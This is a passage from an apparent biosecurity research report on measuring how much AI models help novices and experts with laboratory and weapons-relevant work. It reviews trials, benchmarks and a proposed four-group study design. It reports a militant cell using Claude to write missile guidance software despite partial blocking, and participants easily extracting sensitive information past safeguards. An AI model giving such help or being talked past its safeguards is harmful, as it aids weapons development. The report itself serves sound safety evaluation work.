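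Models can also write instructions for laboratory robots. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on a set of tasks that included this, although SecureBio saw it make simple mistakes such as misaligning lines of code. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. A simulation can test whether the model chooses sensible steps, but it leaves out most of the difficulties that made the robot worse than a person.

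Memory capacity is less of a problem than it used to be. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with downloadable weights that can take in a million tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. That is enough for several long books or months of ordinary laboratory notes. Nazoordeen gave Claude files for his fusor in a similar way, on a smaller scale. In the cloning project, too, the model's memory of earlier rounds consisted of the results in its prompt.

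A model that can process a long notebook may still miss the one important line in it. It also has access only to what somebody recorded. A human mentor may recall details that few people would write down, such as that the learner seemed rushed on the day an experiment failed.

### Software for a weapons cell

Models do the largest share of a mentor's job when the whole task takes place on a computer. In one SecureBio test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82 percent of their original performance on average. The cancer replicators couldn't plan any of their experiments from the published papers alone, but they had to work with living material, whereas the model could test its code as it went.

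Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile programs. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's code.

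The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members returned to Claude to work out why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, so Claude did the work of technical colleagues for at least part of the project.

Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, and it does not report whether Claude found the cause of the failure. It banned the accounts it could connect to the cell, but by then the members had built simulation software that they could run without Claude.

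The case is better evidence about replacing colleagues than about teaching beginners. In all four of the weapons development cases in its report, Anthropic found that the people involved already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. They used Claude to add software skills to a team that could do much of the rest. This fits the concern that a private adviser would let a secret group recruit fewer specialists. Nobody knows how much time the cell saved, because nobody can observe the same people working with human programmers. Anthropic also knows only about the misuse it detects on its own service, so it can't say how many similar groups use downloaded models.

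### What a score leaves out about novices

A test question contains the facts needed to answer it because an expert has decided which details of the experiment matter and included them. Novices often can't do this. Even the expert laboratories that stirred and shook their cells differently would not have mentioned the mixing in their descriptions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice mentions the decisive detail half the time, and that a model given the detail finds the fault 60 percent of the time. The model's chance of a correct diagnosis is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. A human mentor who notices the detail at the bench 90 percent of the time, but then finds the fault only 40 percent of the time, has a 36 percent chance. The model would easily outscore the mentor on a written test but be slightly less useful in the laboratory. It could overtake the mentor by asking questions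 that draw out the detail more often, but a test that provides the full description and accepts a single answer doesn't measure that.

The format of the Virology Capabilities Test also helps models because the answer choices include the correct statements, while someone whose experiment has failed has no such list. OpenAI made the ProtocolQA questions open-ended for this reason, considering that version harder and more realistic.

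A novice also has to decide whether to believe the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra does not get full credit on about four in ten of the virology questions it answers, and its wrong answers may sound as convincing as its right ones. If each attempt takes weeks, a novice who follows one convincing wrong answer can lose more time than several good answers save.

Scores can also underestimate a model's usefulness. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting, longer sessions or more tools might bring out abilities its tests missed. A real user can also send another photograph, ask for a simpler explanation, or try two suggestions and report which one worked.

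The highest scores overstate the help the public can get. SecureBio notes that its figures cover only the questions a model answered, and it obtained them with some safeguards switched off. A novice using the ordinary product would meet more refusals, though an approved researcher might meet fewer, so the same model can be a much better mentor to some people than to others.

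## What trials with AI and human participants have found

In the earliest trials of uplift from AI models, participants wrote plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes one that OpenAI ran with 100 participants. People with GPT-4 did slightly better than people with only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. Nobody had to carry out a plan, so these trials could test only whether a model helps people write a better one.

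### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial with novices in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 people took part, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some of the theory. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours.

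The participants worked on five harmless tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure the RNA in a sample. The researchers treated growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus as the core tasks. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols and no training except in safety. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

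The researchers also cut off human help by blocking e-mail and messaging and letting participants read forums but not post on them. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in how to use such models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

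Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished all three core tasks. Active Site reports the success rates for each task in its own summary.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

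The clearest difference was in growing cells. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5 percent of the other group. The researchers made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one borderline result is weak evidence. But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which also suggests that AI helped.

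The internet group's result on this task may be better evidence about mentorship than the gap between the groups. More than half of the group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher or an AI model. Biologists usually learn sterile technique, and how healthy cells look, from someone experienced, but evidently many beginners can learn enough of both from videos, text and practice to pass a test of whether their cells are alive and multiplying. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic technique without supervision, at least when someone else has stocked the laboratory.

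### How much the trial could detect

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

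The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that the AI models of mid-2025 multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 85 percent. This is fairly good evidence against a very large average effect, but the range is too wide to distinguish well between no effect and a doubling.

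The average effect may also be the wrong measure, because for misuse, AI's effect on unusually able or persistent people matters more than its effect on the typical volunteer. In the internet group, about 14 people assembled the DNA and about nine produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, only one or two people would have managed both, but at least five did. Most of the complete successes therefore seem to have come from a few unusually able or persistent people, and nine finishers are far too few to show how much AI helps people like that. The researchers checked, though, whether prior experience or reasoning ability changed how much AI helped with growing cells, and found no sign that it did.

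AI looked more useful for partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones, so a lead at the early steps tends to carry through to later ones. Still, the models seem to have helped people get started, which can be hard for someone in a room of unfamiliar equipment without instructions.

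### Videos, pictures and the missing mentor

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than with any single website. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. The AI group had three companies' models to choose from, so its votes may have been split. The researchers' explanation is that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. Collins made the same point about things that someone has to point at. A mentor at the bench can both demonstrate a movement and respond to the learner's mistakes, while a video can do only the first and the models could do only the second.

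About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they never used a model to look at their work as a mentor would. Those who uploaded more images, or used the models more overall, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, so this doesn't prove the help was useless. But over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

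Active Site's trial compared a model with the internet but had no group with a human mentor, so it doesn't show how close the models came to replacing a teacher. Its results are compatible with very different outcomes for such a group. If about 6 percent of participants had finished with a biologist's help, the limit would have been time or manual practice, and the models could hardly have done better. The models would look like poor substitutes for a teacher if half had finished.

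### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

When the results came out in February 2026, some people took them as proof that tacit knowledge protects the public, while others said the models hadn't been good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an attempt by SecureBio and RAND to settle this using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group did worse. Before starting any lab work, participants had to work out which of the available pieces would fit together and by what method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

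According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21 percent) went on to succeed. It looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

But the coding counted a request as correct if it included the right materials, and many people had asked for several things at once. The notebooks recorded what they used in their last attempt.

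| What happened to the 77 people in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a wrong combination | 27 |
| Used the right combination but a wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Another 31 were trying to do something impossible, so their failures are not evidence that they lacked manual skill. They lacked a correct answer to a question that can be settled without a laboratory, and the transcripts show that the models often gave them a wrong one. The original paper had also reported that the AI group sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but took about as long to request the right ones.

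The finding doesn't fit neatly into the usual division between information and mentorship. The novices lacked correct information, but the experiment failed because their adviser was wrong and they couldn't tell. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had predicted this. An experienced biologist reviewing the plan might have stopped it before the first attempt. Without one, participants saw only that the experiment had failed.

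If a better adviser had corrected all 31 flawed plans, and these participants had then done as well at the bench as the 29 with sound plans, about 13 more would have succeeded. The AI group's success rate on this task would have doubled from 16 to 32 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan with an unreliable model may also have been more careful experimenters. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some participants with flawed plans might have failed at the bench anyway, so they say only that hands-on success could be as high as 41 percent.

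Missing skill could still be a substantial barrier. Most of the people with a workable plan failed, and 17 of the 77 never asked for materials. Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's essay on the "myth" of the tacit knowledge barrier, so the team was not neutral about the answer. Even so, the study's central evidence is hard to dismiss, because the notebooks record what people actually put together.

Newer models do better on the part of the task that went wrong. When Rodriguez and colleagues compared the two generations, they found that models from 2026 avoided several of the serious errors that the trial's models had made. The older models also performed much worse on badly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. The study compared only the models' advice, and nobody has yet observed what beginners would do with the better advice. Still, the findings weaken the case for using the 2025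 trial as evidence about the models people use now.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The results of a much smaller trial were more favorable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

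With so few people, this could easily be luck. If four of the ten were going to succeed whatever tools they had, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. The paper reports that one more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, which would make four with AI and two without, but it gives the total without AI as three. Either way, the groups differ by one or two people.

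When the volunteers got stuck, a human expert helped them, for example with wording a prompt, without telling them the next step outright. The researchers wanted everyone to get through as much of the procedure as possible, and they warn against treating the internet group's success as what people could do unaided. Both groups had a little mentoring in addition to a model or a search engine, so the results don't show how much the mentoring added.

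The researchers' observations are more informative than the count. In preliminary sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, expecting beginners to prefer it, but people found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one, because they described a typical machine rather than the one the novice had to get working. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that sifting through them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should aim to explain how AI helps or fails to help, rather than rely on statistical tests for which they are too small.

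### Work that stays on the computer

The effect of AI is much larger on tasks that require no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

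The novices' answers were still mostly wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. That is a real improvement, but a novice at that level still gets about five in six questions wrong and may not know which answers are right. The novices' higher score than the experts also means somewhat less because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

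The sample was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, but with only ten people, individual habits can still strongly affect the result. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online.

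In one of the long tasks, all the novices received the published paper describing the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues think that giving everyone this paper at the start narrowed the gap between the groups. It also makes the task more interesting for the question of mentorship, because the task comes closer to measuring what a model adds for someone who already has the right text. But one task with so few participants isn't enough for a firm answer.

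The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes overruling good answers or failing to ask for them. A model can do written tasks without a novice, but someone has to carry out the work in a laboratory. The two trials used models of about the same age, yet AI's benefit was fourfold on the computer and about 1.4-fold at the bench. The tasks were different, so the ratio between these figures means little, but the choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

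Almost 90 percent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. They used ordinary commercial models, so the safeguards of 2025 can't have been much of an obstacle to people with time and several models to try.

### Biologists writing plans

AI companies have mostly tested written plans, which are quicker to collect and safer than laboratory work. For its 2025 models, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found no such trial at the other six developers it checked. Zhang and colleagues report that the help Claude gave in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter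 protections to Claude Opus 4.

Later trials used people who knew more. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes giving biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Protocols | Average critical errors |
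|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But none of them wrote a complete protocol, and the best one contained two critical errors. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. The groups were small, and the people with Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. That may be why the newer Opus 4.6 appears to do worse than Opus 4.5. Here too, the model did about as well alone as with a trained biologist.

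A single critical error is enough to make a protocol fail, so one with two errors and one with seven would both fail if followed exactly, but they would need different amounts of troubleshooting. The participants couldn't run experiments, so neither they nor Claude could learn from a failed one. The trial therefore measures how well a model helps to write a protocol, but not how well it would help to fix one after a bad result. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

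In a second trial, which tested judgment, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts graded the results. They judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they saw no clear advance on earlier models. Several times, a participant proposed an idea that couldn't work, and the model elaborated on it without identifying the problem. By contrast, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed told Jose Padilla to drop a hopeless plan. An adviser that develops every idea it receives can delay a group by months, which is desirable when the group is planning an attack.

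More than a dozen specialists who questioned the same model noticed the same weakness. It stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and it suggested complicated approaches when simple ones would have worked. Their median rating was that it saved an expert meaningful time, but only two of the biologists thought it was as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Several specialists felt that it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field. The novices who assembled the wrong pieces of DNA had even more trouble spotting mistakes.

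### What forecasters expected, and what may have changed

Before Active Site's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median guess was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent. They overestimated the novices even without AI, which is another sign that experts forget how much they had to learn.

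The results did not change the forecasters' estimates very much. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

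Trials like this go out of date quickly. A co-author of the study, writing for the AI evaluator METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but the larger difficulty was finding people able to run it. The co-author also writes that it is unclear whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen outside them. The results may be too low because participants were still learning to use the models, and other people may later build tools that make the models easier to use. But Active Site also supplied a laboratory, the materials and models without classifiers, all of which a real novice would have to find.

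No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with the models of late 2026. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find that 7 percent of the AI group finished the core tasks, rising to 11 percent by 2030. They made those forecasts before SecureBio and RAND reviewed the notebooks. Wrong plans accounted for 31 of the 65 failures in DNA assembly, and if current models no longer suggest them, the 7 percent forecast looks low. How low depends on the rest of the work, because people who assembled the DNA correctly would still have to produce the virus, which fewer than one in five managed in either group.

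## How to measure help with information and help with troubleshooting separately

When researchers compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet, the AI group gets several kinds of help at once. The model finds documents, explains them, plans the work and suggests why an attempt failed. The internet group also gets some help with troubleshooting, from old forum threads. If the AI group does better, researchers can't tell which kind of help was responsible. If it does no better, the model may have been useless, or its bad diagnoses may have offset its good explanations. After Active Site's 2025 trial, Rodriguez and colleagues could explain many of the failures only by going through notebooks and transcripts.

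### A trial with four groups

Researchers could separate the two kinds of help by giving everyone the same good documents and varying only the additional help. They would randomly assign novices to four groups and give them all harmless tasks that involve reading, manual skill and a fair amount of failure, such as building a simple radio or growing yeast.

The documents group gets nothing more. The question group can also ask an AI model single questions, but the model keeps no memory of earlier exchanges. It explains methods but does not interpret a participant's own results, because otherwise someone could get a full diagnosis by describing a failure in one long message. The coaching group has the same model without those limits. It reviews their notebooks and photographs, keeps track of earlier attempts and asks questions. The mentor group has an experienced person who watches the work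 and comments on it but never does it for them.

The mentor's advantage over documents then provides a scale for judging the model. The share of that advantage that AI supplies is

share = (AI − documents) / (mentor − documents)

where each term is a group's success rate. The rates in this table are invented.

| Group | Success rate | Share of the mentor's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10% | 0 |
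| Question | 15% | 0.10 |
| Coaching | 25% | 0.30 |
| Mentor | 60% | 1 |

For the coaching group, the calculation is (25 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 0.30. Answering questions accounts for 0.10 of this, and following the work accounts for the other 0.20. If information were the main limit, the question group would do nearly as well as the coaching group, so a large gap between them would point to troubleshooting. If only the mentor group did well, learners might need to see a movement demonstrated, or might work harder for a person than for a program. A fifth group, whose mentor could exchange only text and photographs with them, would help separate the effect of the mentor's expertise from the effect of having the mentor in the room.

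The share can mislead if it is reported without the success rates. Rates of 1, 2.5 and 6 percent also give a share of 0.30, but hardly anyone can do that task even with a mentor. When the mentor adds little, the denominator is close to zero and the share is meaningless. A poor mentor also makes the model look better, so a trial needs several mentors. The share is negative if the model's advice does more harm than good, and above 1 if the model helps more than the mentor.

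An earlier study of office work, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* by Farach, Cambon and colleagues, varied the kind of help people got instead of their access to it. The 388 participants, all employees of a large retailer, had the same AI tool, and only the structure around its use differed. Those told to use it jointly in pairs, following a set procedure, produced lower-quality documents than those who used it as they liked. More structure evidently does not always help more, so the coaching group might not do better.

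### Keeping the groups apart

The documents group must not use AI, which is harder to enforce than it used to be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers, that participants may use chatbots at home, and that those who know each other may share what they learned. In the 2025 trial, Active Site blocked AI summaries in search results and put the two groups in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

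Leaks of this kind make AI look less useful. If a fifth of the documents group in the example secretly got the full benefit of coaching, the group's success rate would rise from 10 to 13 percent, and the measured share would fall from 0.30 to about 0.26.

The groups should otherwise have the same experience. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving everyone the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that the effect of a better interface isn't mistaken for the effect of the AI's help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may dramatically affect performance, and a bonus for finishing may come closer to a determined person's motivation than an hourly wage.

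### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent risk of reporting one when none exists. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a common approximation gives the number of people per group as

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends accepting only a 0.5 percent risk for new claims about AI's effects, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81.

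| Success rates to tell apart | People per group, 5% risk | People per group, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 60% | 27 | 46 |
| 10% and 25% | 97 | 164 |
| 15% and 25% | 247 | 420 |
| 5% and 10% | 431 | 733 |

Four groups of 97 make 388 people, about two and a half times as many as in the 2025 trial. In the invented example, that is enough to test whether coaching by AI beats documents. But the most important comparison for separating information from troubleshooting is between the question group, at 15 percent, and the coaching group, at 25 percent, and it needs 247 people per group.

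Even with 97 people in each group, an estimated share of 0.30 would have a 95 percent range of about 0.10 to 0.50. Researchers would need four times as many people to halve that range. Giving each of the 97 learners in the mentor group half an hour of help in each of 39 sessions would take about 1,900 hours. Cutting that group to 30 would save more than two-thirds of the mentors' time and widen the range only slightly, to between 0.08 and 0.52, because most of the uncertainty comes from the AI group.

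### Scoring steps and coding failures

Success at a whole project is a poor measure of help when the project is hard, because most people will fail even if AI slightly improves their chances at each step. If a project had five independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, about 8 percent of people would finish. If AI raised the chance at every step to 70 percent, about 17 percent would finish, and a trial would need roughly 203 people per group to detect the change. Scoring the steps separately gives five results per person instead of one. If each person's results were unrelated, about 71 people per group would be enough. Able people tend to do well at every step, so the real number would be higher, but probably still below 203.

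Step scores are easier to interpret if everyone attempts every step. In the 2025 trial, participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the people who reached the later task were a selected group. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, by giving them a good sample to continue with. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. Such tasks work well if AI has a large effect, but if the effect is modest, both groups score near zero and the researchers learn very little. A mixture of easy and hard tasks therefore seems safer.

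Researchers can't tell from a failure rate what a better adviser would have prevented, so they should also code why each attempt failed:

- Wrong information: the plan could not have worked.
- Wrong diagnosis: after an earlier failure, the participant blamed the wrong cause and changed the wrong thing.
- Poor execution: the plan was sound but the participant carried it out badly.
- Lack of time: the work was going well when the trial ended.

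The cause of failure can change from one attempt to the next. In the DNA task, many people in the AI group used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt. On a first attempt, that error is wrong information. Anyone who had already failed with a wrong combination had also misdiagnosed the earlier failure, because they hadn't traced it to the fault in their plan. Researchers who code only the last attempt can't tell these cases apart.

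Diagnosis would be easier to score if researchers planted the fault themselves, because they would know the right answer and could record how many tries each person needed to find it. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest mislabeled samples or incomplete supplies as obstacles that people without AI might find hard to diagnose. Both the fault and anything a confused beginner might do in response must be harmless.

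Two people should code each failure independently, without knowing which group the participant was in. Chat transcripts would reveal the group, so coders should start with the notebooks, then use the transcripts to find out whether a mistake came from a document, the model or the participant. This takes a lot of work. METR's account of the 2025 trial mentions how hard it is to go through hundreds of pages and notice where models gave wrong advice.

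### Description or significance tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose own trial had ten volunteers, would not design a study around power calculations. They argue that a formal test of whether uplift occurred doesn't make sense, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of how many mistakes people made at each stage, what kind they were, and how people used the model. Their best evidence for this approach is the nonexistent red button, a problem that a count of successes would not have revealed.

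Because people differ, researchers have good reason to study more of them and assign them at random, but they should still measure an average. Observers who watch ten people can easily mistake chance for a pattern, and they can't estimate how much a mentor contributed from descriptions. *Principles and Guidelines* sets its strict threshold because early studies in a young field become precedents for later ones, but it also tells researchers to collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to find out how an effect came about. A four-group trial could apply the threshold and collect these records too.

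The strict threshold reduces the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but it raises the risk of missing a dangerous one, which may be the worse mistake in safety work. Reporting the range of plausible effects is more useful than reporting only whether the result was significant. If the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a tripling, the trial is not grounds for reassurance.

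Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for group size. If a determined person has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, so that researchers can see successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. But if each of 100 people has a 1 percent chance of success, there is still a 37 percent chance that none succeed. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success requires 299 people. The rule also uses the chance of giving up as if it were the chance of success. Someone that persistent would make about 100 attempts on average, far more than a volunteer can in a short trial. A larger group of less persistent people doesn't reproduce the learning that comes with repeated tries.

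### Novices or experts

Trained people will probably benefit from a new model before novices do, because they can describe a problem accurately and recognize a wrong answer. If so, a trial with novices would detect the benefit only after trained people already had it. Some past attackers had training, including senior members of Aum, and the FBI concluded that an Army biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

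Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a country with 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, would have about 300 such people in the general public and 0.2 among the biologists. Experts would pose the greater total danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This is quite possible if a novice's chance is close to zero, but then a model that raised it even to a small chance could make novices the greater danger. Trials with experts are therefore better as an early warning, and trials with novices show whether the danger has spread to a much larger population. People with a biology degree but little laboratory experience lie in between, and they far outnumber specialists.

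The kind of help that matters may also depend on who receives it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that specialists are likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, specialists in a four-group trial might gain most from coaching, and experts from neighboring fields might gain most from answers to single questions.

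Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of uplift in experts. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure, and that such work needs closer oversight. It recommends starting pilot studies now. Because experts differ widely, researchers could have each one do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of them using AI first. But those who use AI first may learn things from it that help them with the second task. Finding out whether AI helps experts more than novices would require a much larger trial, since *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as testing one.

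### Results that age

In August 2025, during the trial, participants in the AI group gained access to GPT-5 and then to Claude Opus 4.1, so the results reflect a mixture of models. Researchers could keep one version throughout, but it would be out of date by the time they published.

METR proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps one every six months, independent of companies' release schedules. Companies would still test each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would check whether benchmark scores still predicted what people could do. METR accepts that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. No one can recall a model that people have downloaded, so evidence that arrives six months later is too late. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to build.

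Regular trials need not cost much more than the benchmarks they check. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial between those of two leading biology benchmarks, estimated at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an additional model is fairly cheap once participants are in place. A larger trial with mentors would cost more, but results from the documents and mentor groups, half of the four-group design, would stay useful for longer because those groups use no AI. Later rounds would have to keep the same tasks and equipment, but could then recruit new people mainly for the two AI groups, plus a few for the documents group to check that novices hadn't changed. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, lists standardized task libraries and versioned test systems among the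 emerging solutions.

### What cheaper methods can replace

Benchmarks can test without a trial whether a model has the necessary knowledge and, increasingly, whether it can use that knowledge to choose the next step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A model like this might do well in the question group and poorly in the coaching group. The scores may be too harsh, however, because the laboratory's decision wasn't necessarily the only sensible one.

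*Words to World* (2026) comes closer to testing troubleshooting. Its simulated biology laboratory can contain hidden faults, and the model has to choose camera views, carry out one operation at a time, and collect fresh evidence before retrying a step that may have failed. The test is cheap enough to repeat for every new model. But the model collects its own evidence, whereas a novice's adviser depends on what the novice notices. To get around this, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a large trial once, finding the points where AI helped or failed to help, and turning recordings of those points into a benchmark for later models.

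Expert reviewers can judge, without laboratory work, whether a written plan could succeed. They are worse at predicting what beginners will manage, as the virologists' forecasts for the 2025 trial showed. Automated graders would be cheaper, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, concluded that the accuracy of their grader needed more rigorous study.

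Researchers can reuse a trial's transcripts by putting a novice's original questions to a newer model and checking whether the advice has improved, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. This works best for the first question in a conversation. A better answer would have changed what the novice said and tried next, so the rest of the old conversation no longer applies. To find out what people do with the better advice, researchers still have to run a laboratory trial with new participants.

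## Which model behaviors most deserve restriction

Developers have to decide what their models should refuse, although no trial has yet separated the effect of providing information from the effect of helping with troubleshooting. For each kind of help, they can ask what the user could get elsewhere, how much the help raises the chance of success, how severe the harm would be, and what honest users would lose if the model refused.

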